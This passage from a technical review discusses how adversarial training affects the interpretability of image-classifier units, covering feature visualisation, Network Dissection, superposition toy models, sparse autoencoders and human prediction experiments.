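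Engstrom and colleagues also changed one picture until its activations across the penultimate layer were close to those of another. In a standard network, they could do this with almost no visible change to the first picture, but in a robust network it had to become visibly similar to the second. They took this as a sign that the layer represents what people see. This conclusion calls for some caution, because people often failed to recognise Feather and colleagues' metamers even when the network was robust.

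### What an optimised image can hide

An optimised image shows what activates a unit most strongly, but the unit may also respond to other things. For example, if a unit's activation is 1.0 for stripes and 0.9 for bicycle wheels, gradient ascent may produce only stripes, and a person who saw the image would not expect the unit to respond to wheels.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's feature visualisation can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy. A new unit copies the output of an existing unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and of one that responds to doughnuts when the input is synthetic. Feature visualisation starts from noise and never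 produces a convincing photograph, so it shows a doughnut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. Giving every unit in the last layer such a circuit lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method relies on optimised images activating units much more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 extra filters that are inactive at ordinary activation levels but dominate at extreme ones. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, but the network's accuracy did not change.

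Ordinary training is unlikely to produce either trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They made an image for each class unit in the last layer and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most layers, then, an image made for the "cat" unit caused activations that did not resemble those caused by photographs of cats.

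They also proved that a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that cause them, are not enough to predict its response to other images. Without further knowledge of the unit, no method can guarantee better predictions than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations. For neural networks in general, one cannot even reliably tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, though one can if the activation can only change slowly as the image changes.

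That exception might seem to cover robust networks. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most $L$ for each unit of L2 distance. At distance $d$ from the optimised image, the activation is then at least

$$1 - L\,d$$

and it stays above 0.5 as long as $d < 1/(2L)$. With $L = 1/6$, this covers a distance of 3, the limit that Chen and colleagues used in training. But two photographs of 224 × 224 pixels whose colour values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart, so $L$ would have to be below 1/232. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. It limits how much the loss changes near the training pictures and does not directly limit any unit's activation.

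Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in standard networks, so their results do not show how robust networks would do. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and always combining them with dataset images. Engstrom and colleagues combined the two, which makes their evidence stronger than visualisations alone. But both kinds of image show only a unit's strongest responses, where units tend to look most consistent.

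### Fewer units for dogs and more for sky

A direct way to test whether robust units stand for human concepts is to compare them with labelled pictures. Chen and colleagues applied Network Dissection to standard and robust versions of three architectures, all trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 56.5% | 0.2% |
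| AlexNet, robust | 39.8% | 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 43.6% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 57.9% | 36.1% |

Chen and colleagues examined five layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 and twelve of GoogLeNet. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, and reduced the number of object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In AlexNet, the number of colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by only 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. Across the three architectures, 10% to 15% of units switched to detecting colours and textures, often in the higher layers.

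The units that still detected objects tended to detect simpler ones. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Broden counts sky and ceilings as objects, so the total number of object detectors doesn't reflect this shift toward simpler objects.

Robust units also matched fewer concepts on average. Chen and colleagues counted a concept as a match if a unit's IoU with it was at least 0.01. The average fell from 26.1 concepts per unit in the standard AlexNet to 22.4 in the robust one, and ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. This suggests that robust units respond to a narrower range of pictures, but the count does not directly measure polysemanticity, because an IoU of 0.01 is a very weak match and related concepts such as "sky" and "blue" count separately.

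A simple calculation suggests why colours and large backgrounds might do well under adversarial training. If a unit responds to the average of $n$ colour values, an attack with an L2 limit of $\varepsilon$ can shift that average by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 3$, an attack can shift the average pixel value by about 4 levels out of 255 over a patch of sky that fills a quarter of a 224 × 224 picture, and by about 44 levels over a dog's nose 10 pixels across. Units compute more than averages, but a unit that depends on small details is generally easier to disturb than one that adds up evidence over a large area.

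Chen and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their robust networks were smoother than those of standard networks. In AlexNet, the smoother filters blocked most of the random noise added to a picture, which the standard filters let through. Averaged over all layers, the filters were also smoother in robust AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but not in robust ResNet-50.

Lower accuracy is another possible explanation for the missing object detectors. Robust GoogLeNet is 26 percentage points less accurate than the standard version, so it may have fewer dog detectors because it is worse at recognising dogs. Chen and colleagues had no standard network as inaccurate as the robust ones, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy.

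The same shift appears in a much smaller network. Khan (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training and labelled the units with CLIP-Dissect during training. In the last group of convolutional layers, the counts at the end were:

| Label | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Any colour | 2 | 30 |
| Dog | 15 | 1 |
| Car | 11 | 3 |
| Cat | 10 | 3 |

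Units in the two networks responded to similar concepts at first and began to diverge after about five passes through the data. The standard network had many units that responded to dogs, cars and cats, which are among the ten classes it had to identify, while the robust network had few. The robust network was also less accurate, at 83.4% against 94.3%. Khan suggests that losing units for high-level concepts may be a significant cause of this gap, but the experiment did not test the direction of cause and effect.

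Rao and colleagues' robust network was also less class-specific than their standard one on ordinary pictures. The gates that handwritten 0s and 1s opened overlapped by 66% in the robust network and 60% in the standard one. An attack raised the overlap less in the robust network, to 70%, than in the standard one, where it reached 78%.

### Shape preference and "texture" units

Robust networks have more texture detectors than standard networks, but they depend less on texture when they classify pictures. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of network on 1,200 pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Counting only the pictures that a network classified by either shape or texture, robust networks chose the shape's class 67% of the time on average, and standard networks chose it 25% of the time.

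Tests that removed either texture or shape also suggested that the robust network relied more on shape than the standard one did. Chen and colleagues took pictures that both ResNet-50s had classified correctly, cut them into pieces and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but destroys shape. The standard network still classified 58% correctly and the robust one 34%. On silhouettes, which keep only the shape, the standard network classified 4% correctly and the robust one 22%.

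The apparent contradiction comes partly from the word "texture". Broden's texture labels include "striped", "banded" and "spiralled", which are patterns of lines and curves, and lines and curves also form the outlines of objects. In the robust AlexNet's first layer, units labelled "striped" responded to edges. Chen and colleagues suggest extending Broden with patterns such as single lines and silhouettes. Without such labels, an edge detector may receive a texture label because no other label fits better. Network Dissection's texture labels are also less reliable than its object labels.

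Ablation confirmed that units with texture labels also help the network recognise shapes. One unit in the standard AlexNet, labelled "spiralled", responds to circular patterns, including clocks and car wheels. Removing it changed the network's answers for 18 pictures it had classified by shape and 22 it had classified by texture. Removing a robust AlexNet unit labelled "banded", which helps to recognise knives and bottles, changed 17 and 19 answers respectively.

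On average, removing a texture-labelled unit from the standard AlexNet changed nearly twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many of each. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust units are generalists that favour neither cue. However, their scores are raw counts, and the networks did not start with equal numbers of both kinds of answer. About 65% of the robust AlexNet's answers were based on shape, so equal counts mean that a larger share of its texture-based answers changed. The results therefore support the claim that texture units contribute to shape recognition better than the claim that these units favour neither cue.

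Training on stylised images helps separate the effects of shape preference from those of robustness. Researchers repaint each ImageNet picture in a random artistic style, so its texture no longer indicates its class. Chen and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained only on such pictures. It classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Like the robust ResNet-50, it had more colour and texture detectors than the standard network and fewer object and part detectors. After fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet pictures, it classified images by texture 80% of the time, and its number of object and part detectors rose again.

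This training involved no attacks, so the shift towards simpler units is not specific to adversarial training. Both methods make fine texture a less reliable guide to the class. If many "dog" units in standard networks respond mainly to fur, either method would make those units less useful for classification. One unit in a standard AlexNet, labelled "cobwebbed", fits this idea. It helps the network recognise animals by their fur, and removing it changed 17 texture-based answers but only 3 shape-based ones.

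### Units that follow the attack instead of the picture

A standard network may have more units that respond to objects, but those units can be unreliable. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) altered each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in ten ways, each aimed at a different wrong class. They then compared the ordinary and altered pictures that most activated each unit.

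One unit in a VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. In altered photographs, it responded to many kinds of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but it did not respond to actual birds. In each network, the more closely related the classes of ordinary photographs a unit responded to, the more its responses to altered photographs followed the attacker's target class instead of the visible content.

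Dong and colleagues concluded that such units do not truly detect objects. That is a strong conclusion, because a successful attack has to change activations somewhere between the pixels and the class scores, and late units closely linked to a class are likely to change too. But the result does show that a unit with a high IoU on ordinary photographs is not necessarily a dependable detector. It also fits the later account of non-robust features, since a unit that responds to signs of a bird that people cannot see can fail to respond to the bird itself.

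Their remedy was to add a term to adversarial training that keeps a layer's activations $\phi$ similar for an ordinary picture $x$ and its altered version $x^*$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,L(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(x^*,y) + \beta\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\rVert_2^2$$

The first two terms reward the right answer for both the ordinary and the altered picture. The last term penalises changes in the last convolutional layer even when the answer stays right. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. Afterwards, the altered pictures that most strongly activated a unit usually showed the same things as the ordinary pictures that did so.

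A shorter paper with the same title, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, added a test with Network Dissection. The attacks in this version of the training took only one step. The table shows the percentage of units that matched an object or a texture:

| Network | Objects, ordinary pictures | Textures, ordinary pictures | Objects, attacked pictures | Textures, attacked pictures |
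|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 17.2 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 16.4 | 20.7 | 11.3 | 18.8 |
| VGG-16, standard | 34.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| VGG-16, adversarial | 30.9 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18, standard | 33.8 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 33.8 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 15.0 |

On ordinary pictures, the share of texture units rose in all three architectures, as in Chen and colleagues' networks. The share of object units fell slightly in two of them and stayed the same in ResNet-18, even though that network's accuracy dropped from 66.3% to 54.0%.

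The total for all six categories of concept rose from 38.7% to 42.2% in AlexNet, from 62.4% to 64.6% in VGG-16 and from 57.5% to 69.8% in ResNet-18. By that measure, adversarial training made every network more interpretable, but texture units account for most of the rise in ResNet-18. For anyone who distrusts Network Dissection's texture labels and excludes those units, AlexNet and VGG-16 became slightly less interpretable.

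After adversarial training, VGG-16 kept many more of its object units under attack, but ResNet-18 kept hardly any more than before. Dong and colleagues compared their networks only with ordinarily trained ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra term rather than from adversarial training alone.

### Finding spurious features with robust units

Units in robust networks can be useful even if they don't identify objects perfectly. Singla and Feizi (2021) used them in *Salient ImageNet* to look for spurious features, which often appear with an object but are not part of it, such as fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

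Researchers estimated how much each of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of a robust ResNet-50 contributed to a class by multiplying the unit's average activation by its weight for that class. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they kept the five units with the largest contributions. Five people then judged whether the unit in each of the 1,160 unit-class pairs responded mainly to the object, to something else or to the background.

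The participants saw the five pictures that most activated the unit, a map of the active region, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more. The altered versions helped when the map was ambiguous. In one case, the map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the unit responded to the wires.

The majority judged 160 pairs, across 93 classes, to be spurious. Singla and Feizi then checked whether these judgements held beyond the five pictures. For each spurious pair, they took the 65 training pictures from the class with the highest activations of the unit, and showed new participants the five strongest and five weakest. For 152 of the 160 pairs, or 95%, the majority agreed that the active regions in both groups showed the same thing.

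This evidence that robust units are consistent is encouraging but narrow. The 65 pictures are the top 5% of a single class, so a unit that responds to both water behind ducks and shiny metal in pictures of cars would pass the test for ducks despite being polysemantic. Participants also checked only the pairs that the first group had called spurious.

The method is mainly useful for examining standard networks, which are more accurate than robust ones. Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the robust units marked and measured how much accuracy a standard ResNet-50 lost. Without noise, it classified 95.4% of the selected pictures of drakes correctly. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. The robust units therefore helped find a weakness in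 a different network, and the noise test confirmed that weakness whether or not the two networks have matching units.

### Simpler units and longer explanations

Calling a unit "interpretable" can mean that it is easy to describe or that its description explains much of what the network does, and one can increase while the other decreases. A unit that responds to average brightness is easy to describe, but that description does little to explain why the network recognised a dog. A dog unit's description explains more, provided that the unit responds to dogs and not just to fur or to image changes that people cannot see.

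Adversarial training seems to make single units easier to interpret, but it may make the network's decisions harder to explain in terms of those units. Visualising a unit in a robust network is more likely to produce a recognisable image, and the unit tends to match fewer concepts. But if the network has few dog units, explaining why it classified a picture as a dog may require listing units for colours, edges and curves and describing how later layers combine them.

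Chen and colleagues point out that if each robust unit computes a simpler function, a robust network needs more units to do the work of a standard one. They note that this agrees with other evidence that adversarial training benefits from larger networks. Anyone trying to understand the whole network would then have more units to study, though each would be simpler.

People may not be able to predict a unit's responses even when the features it responds to are simple, so researchers have also tested a robust ResNet-50 with human participants.

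## Superposition and the number of features per unit

One theory of why robust networks have simpler units is that standard networks pack too many features into each layer. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a wheel. A layer with 256 units that represents 1,000 features cannot have a separate unit for each one. According to the theory, this crowding makes single units respond to several features and makes the network easy to attack. Adversarial training should therefore reduce the crowding and leave units that each respond to fewer features.

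### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a real network, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks whose features they chose themselves. The input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ hidden units, fewer than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

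$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^Th + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in activation space that represents feature $i$. The network reads the feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with that direction, adding a constant $b_i$ and replacing a negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared error $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

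If every feature is present in every input, a network with $m$ units stores only the $m$ most important features, in directions at right angles to one another. As features become rarer, it stores more than $m$ of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, a network with two units and five features stores two features when they are common. As they become rarer, it stores pairs of features in opposite directions, and then all five in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

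*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which one unit stores two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1. The unit holds the difference $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the network reads the features as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are correct unless both features are present, in which case $h$ is zero and both readings are 0.

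Suppose each of the two features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other. They occur together in 0.25% of inputs, so the expected squared error when they share a unit is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. A unit that stored only the first feature would miss the second in 5% of inputs, for an error of 0.05, ten times as much. The two methods would be equally good if each feature were present in half of the inputs, so sharing a unit reduces the error only when features are rarer than that. The benefit also depends on the ReLU step, because without it the best possible reading explains only half of each feature's variance.

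Features can also overlap partially. Suppose a layer represents fur by the direction (1, 0) and wheels by (0.2, 0.98). Their dot product is 0.2, so a wheel at full strength produces a reading of 0.2 for fur in a picture with no fur. This false reading is called interference. Adding a constant of −0.2 removes it but also lowers the reading for real fur from 1 to 0.8. In a larger layer, ten features that each overlapped with fur by 0.2 could together produce a false reading of 2, but ten rare features seldom occur together.

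### Polysemantic units without superposition

If a layer stores more features than it has units, at least one unit must be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features. But a layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. When a rotation of 45 degrees made two units each respond to both beds and lamps, the directions for beds and lamps stayed at right angles and did not interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the directions overlap and whether the features can still be read back, rather than by how single units respond.

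Units can also become polysemantic by chance. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, made units polysemantic even though there was no shortage of units. The redundancy that dropout encourages may be another cause. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Reducing superposition would not remove polysemanticity that has other causes.

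The basic toy model cannot show whether single units are interpretable. If a rotation $O$ turns $W$ into $OW$, then

$$(OW)^T(OW) = W^TW$$

and the network's output stays the same for every input. No nonlinear step acts on the hidden units, so their axes are no more meaningful than any others.

Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU step on the hidden units, and the features in these networks did line up with units. Each unit represented one feature when features were common, but more units became polysemantic as features became rarer. In a version that computed absolute values, many units had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a unit's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features. La Rosa and colleagues later found a similar pattern in image classifiers.

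### How overlap could help an attacker

Interference is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But an attacker can change many features slightly so that the interference from all of them pushes one reading in the same direction.

Suppose 400 features share 100 units, and each feature's direction has length 1. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the sum of the squared overlaps, counting each pair of features once in each direction:

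$$\frac{n(n-m)}{m} = \frac{400\times300}{100} = 1200$$

If the features share this overlap equally, each has a total overlap of 3. Ignoring the ReLU step, an input change of length $\varepsilon$ can then shift one feature's reading by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+3} = 2\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ if no features overlapped. A quarter of this shift comes from changing the feature itself, and the rest from changing the features that overlap with it.

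Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per unit. They hesitated to extend this result to real networks, but noted that it could explain why robust networks are less accurate and might be easier to interpret, since a network would have to give up features to become robust. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the input.

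Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on classification. Small networks received evidence for several classes, encoded it in fewer units than there were classes, and had to identify the class with the most evidence. With 90 classes and 30 units, PGD attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the best attack calculated from the overlaps, compared with 0 for random changes. Shi and colleagues report that when there were as many units as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

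Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. A network could therefore be vulnerable for other reasons, and adversarial training could make it more robust without reducing superposition.

### Adversarial training in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, each at a different sparsity. They estimated the number of features per unit from the sum of all squared weights in $W$, because a stored feature's direction has a length of about 1 and a dropped feature's has a length of about 0.

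With attacks like those of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability correlated with the number of features per unit at about 0.99. With gradient-based attacks, vulnerability also rose overall with the number of features per unit, but it dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

Gorton and Lewis then trained networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this lowered both vulnerability and the estimated number of features per unit. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, average interference was twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per unit, so reduced superposition may not be the only reason for their robustness.

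A sum of squared weights can also fall without the network dropping any features. If every direction became 10% shorter, the sum would fall by 19%. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) therefore counted dropped features directly, defining them as those whose directions were shorter than 0.01. Robust networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels tested from 0.78 to 0.90, a range Elimadi chose because the difference was consistent there. At a sparsity of 0.98 or more, both kinds of network kept every feature.

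To find out which features adversarial training removes, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The robust network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. The standard network dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the layer.

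However, these weak features don't represent the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described very well. The attack could be a tenth as long as the average input, whose length comes almost entirely from the strong features. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three strong features are active at once, with values near 5.7, so the average input has a length of roughly 9.4 and the attack can have a length of about 0.94. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so one such attack could shift about 20 weak features by their full range, and keeping them would be of little use.

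The weak features also hardly matter to the toy network's task. They are a thirtieth of the size of the strong ones, and because the error is squared, missing a weak feature adds only 1/900 as much to the loss as missing a strong one. By contrast, non-robust features in photographs can be very useful for classification, as Ilyas and colleagues showed.

A better test would give some small features a high importance $I_i$, so that dropping them would greatly increase the loss. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment only approximates the original distinction, because the toy networks reconstruct their input and have no classes to predict. Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfered more than kept ones, but the formula in the paper compares the rows of $W$, which correspond to hidden units, instead of the columns, which correspond to features.

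### Sparse autoencoders and evidence from ImageNet

Researchers cannot read the feature directions of a real network from a matrix like $W$. They estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the activations $a$ of one layer:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a + c), \qquad a' = W_{\text{dec}}z$$

Training minimises $\lVert a-a'\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$. $z$ has more entries than the layer has units, and the $\lambda$ term keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction. The TopK variant has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

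An autoencoder produces candidate directions whether or not the network uses them. Shi and colleagues cite a study that compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The latter scored almost as well on several common tests, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found features the network uses.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on a standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet and on robust ones trained with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. Whether allowed 8, 16 or 32 active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. They describe the last group of layers as having 2,048 channels, which appears to be a mistake because that group has 512 in a ResNet-18.

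Having fewer features active in each picture could also lower the error, although the researchers could not think of any cause other than reduced superposition. Suppose 16 equally strong features, all at right angles, are active in every picture. An autoencoder limited to 8 entries would miss half of the squared length of the activations. If only 8 such features were active, it could reconstruct the activations perfectly. The features don't overlap in either case, so the lower error would not mean less superposition.

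Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder entries were active in the last group of layers. The average was 126 for ordinary pictures, 128 for pictures altered by a one-step attack and 351 for pictures altered by PGD. The increase under PGD fits the idea that attacks activate many features at once, but an autoencoder might also need more entries to describe any unusual pattern of activations.

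### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it in every kind of network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and found that the effect can go either way. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each entry accounted for. The effective number of features $F$ is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of units $N$ gives the features per unit:

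$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four entries have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $F$ is only 2.6, because one entry accounts for most of the activation. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives $\psi$, so in a layer with two units $\psi$ is 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues treat values above 1 as superposition. In toy networks, the measure correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

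The experiments used fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of several widths. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or CIFAR-10 pictures, and the digit and clothing tasks had two to ten classes.

| Networks | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
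| One hidden layer of 8 units | Fewer, for any number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 fully connected or 64 convolutional units | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues explain this by comparing a network's capacity with the demands of its task. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one with little capacity has to give up features that attacks can exploit. In line with this, the increase in the late layers of ResNet-18 disappeared when they cut the network's width to a quarter. Exceptions included networks in which moderate adversarial training added features but stronger training removed them.

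An increase in effective features does not always mean more superposition. If a layer went from 0.2 features per unit to 0.8, it would have four times as many features but could still give each one a direction at right angles to the others. The absolute numbers also depend on the size and settings of the autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks under the same settings.

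These results are compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-18 may have little spare capacity for it, although it has plenty for CIFAR-10. The two measures also describe different things. Suppose one network has 1,000 equally common features with 8 active in each picture, and another has 500 with 16 active. The first has more effective features, but an autoencoder limited to 8 entries could reconstruct its activations more accurately. Applying both measures to robust ImageNet networks of different widths would show whether capacity explains the difference.

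### Dropout can remove features and still mix units

Bereska and colleagues also measured the effect of dropout, using an artificial task instead of images. Each input contained three groups of four bits and a signal that selected one group. The network had to decide whether that group contained an odd number of ones. Each network had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 units.

As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90%, the effective number of features fell by up to 50%, with the largest drops in narrow networks. Accuracy also fell, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they were worse at the task.

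This may seem to conflict with the evidence that dropout makes units polysemantic, but both can happen in the same layer. Suppose a layer of four units has one feature per unit without dropout. With dropout, it might keep only beds and lamps, with strengths $b$ and $l$, and store them in the redundant mixture described earlier:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Features per unit | Polysemantic units |
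|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | Bed | Lamp | Fur | Wheel | 1 | 0 |
| With dropout | $b$ | $l$ | $b+l$ | $b+2l$ | 0.5 | 2 |

The number of features per unit has halved, but two of the four units have become harder to interpret. Adversarial training could likewise reduce the number of features in a layer without making its units easier to interpret.

### Whether any unit becomes easier to interpret

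No experiment has yet shown that reducing the number of features per unit makes a unit easier to interpret. The toy networks used by Gorton and Lewis and by Elimadi cannot show this because their hidden units can be rotated freely. The autoencoder experiments estimate features for a whole layer and do not examine its individual units. Both Elimadi and Bereska et al. leave the question open.

Chen and colleagues found that units in their robust AlexNet matched slightly fewer concepts on average. But they did not measure superposition, so something other than reduced superposition may have caused the decrease.

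Evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that a layer can gain features while losing units that match objects, so the number of features is a poor guide to what the units detect. The robust ResNet-18 that Khan examined had fewer units for objects, scenes and parts than the standard one. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can greatly increase the effective number of features in the late layers of the same architecture on the same dataset. The comparison is indirect because Bereska and colleagues trained their own networks rather than using Khan's.

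Several existing scores measure how consistently a unit responds to one concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists three earlier scores and proposes another. One of the earlier scores, used in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses a separate image model to measure the similarity of the pictures that activate a unit, and it works for both ordinary units and autoencoder entries. Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi, and Bereska and colleagues used none of these scores. Measuring both superposition and the consistency of single units in the same standard and robust networks would test the link directly, especially if the networks were equally accurate.

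## Whether people can predict what a unit responds to

Someone who understands a unit should be able to tell which of two new images will activate it more. Borowski and colleagues based an experiment on this idea in 2021, and several later studies of image classifiers have used versions of it. The experiment tests units more directly than estimates of superposition do, because it has people make predictions about single units.

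### The two-choice task

A participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one they think belongs with the strongly activating images, and the unit's score is the share of correct answers.

Guessing gives 50%. If a participant recognises the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is

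$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

so a score of 80% corresponds to recognising the answer in 60% of trials.

The task doesn't need a list of concepts, so a unit that responds to the corners of rooms, which have no label in Broden, can get a perfect score if people notice the corners. The task can also test feature visualisations if researchers use them as the reference images instead of photographs. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs would then score lower if its visualisation clearly showed a doughnut.

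A unit can score high even if it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one kind of thing. For example, if a unit responds to both cats' faces and cars, and the nine reference images include both, people may predict its responses well.

### Nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used this task to compare nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million captioned ones. The nine included both a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one trained with an L2 limit.

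The researchers sampled 84 units per network by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Each participant completed 40 trials on different units. For each network and type of reference image, they recruited people until 63 had passed the quality checks, which gave 30 answers per unit. In total, over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, of which 76,000 answers passed the checks.

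When the reference images were natural exemplars, people scored close to 80% on all nine networks, whatever the network's size or training data. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores.

The study could reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks, but not one of 3 or 4. In a pilot, the standard deviation between units was 15 points, so the average for 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two networks has one of about 2.3. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had decided that only a difference of at least 10 points would matter in practice.

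### A better picture of the unit

When the reference images were feature visualisations, participants did significantly better on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the length of the search and the variety of the images separately for each unit, so badly chosen settings do not explain the standard network's poorer result.

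Natural exemplars were still far more helpful than visualisations for every network, including the robust one. With natural exemplars, the robust network had no advantage large enough to matter in practice.

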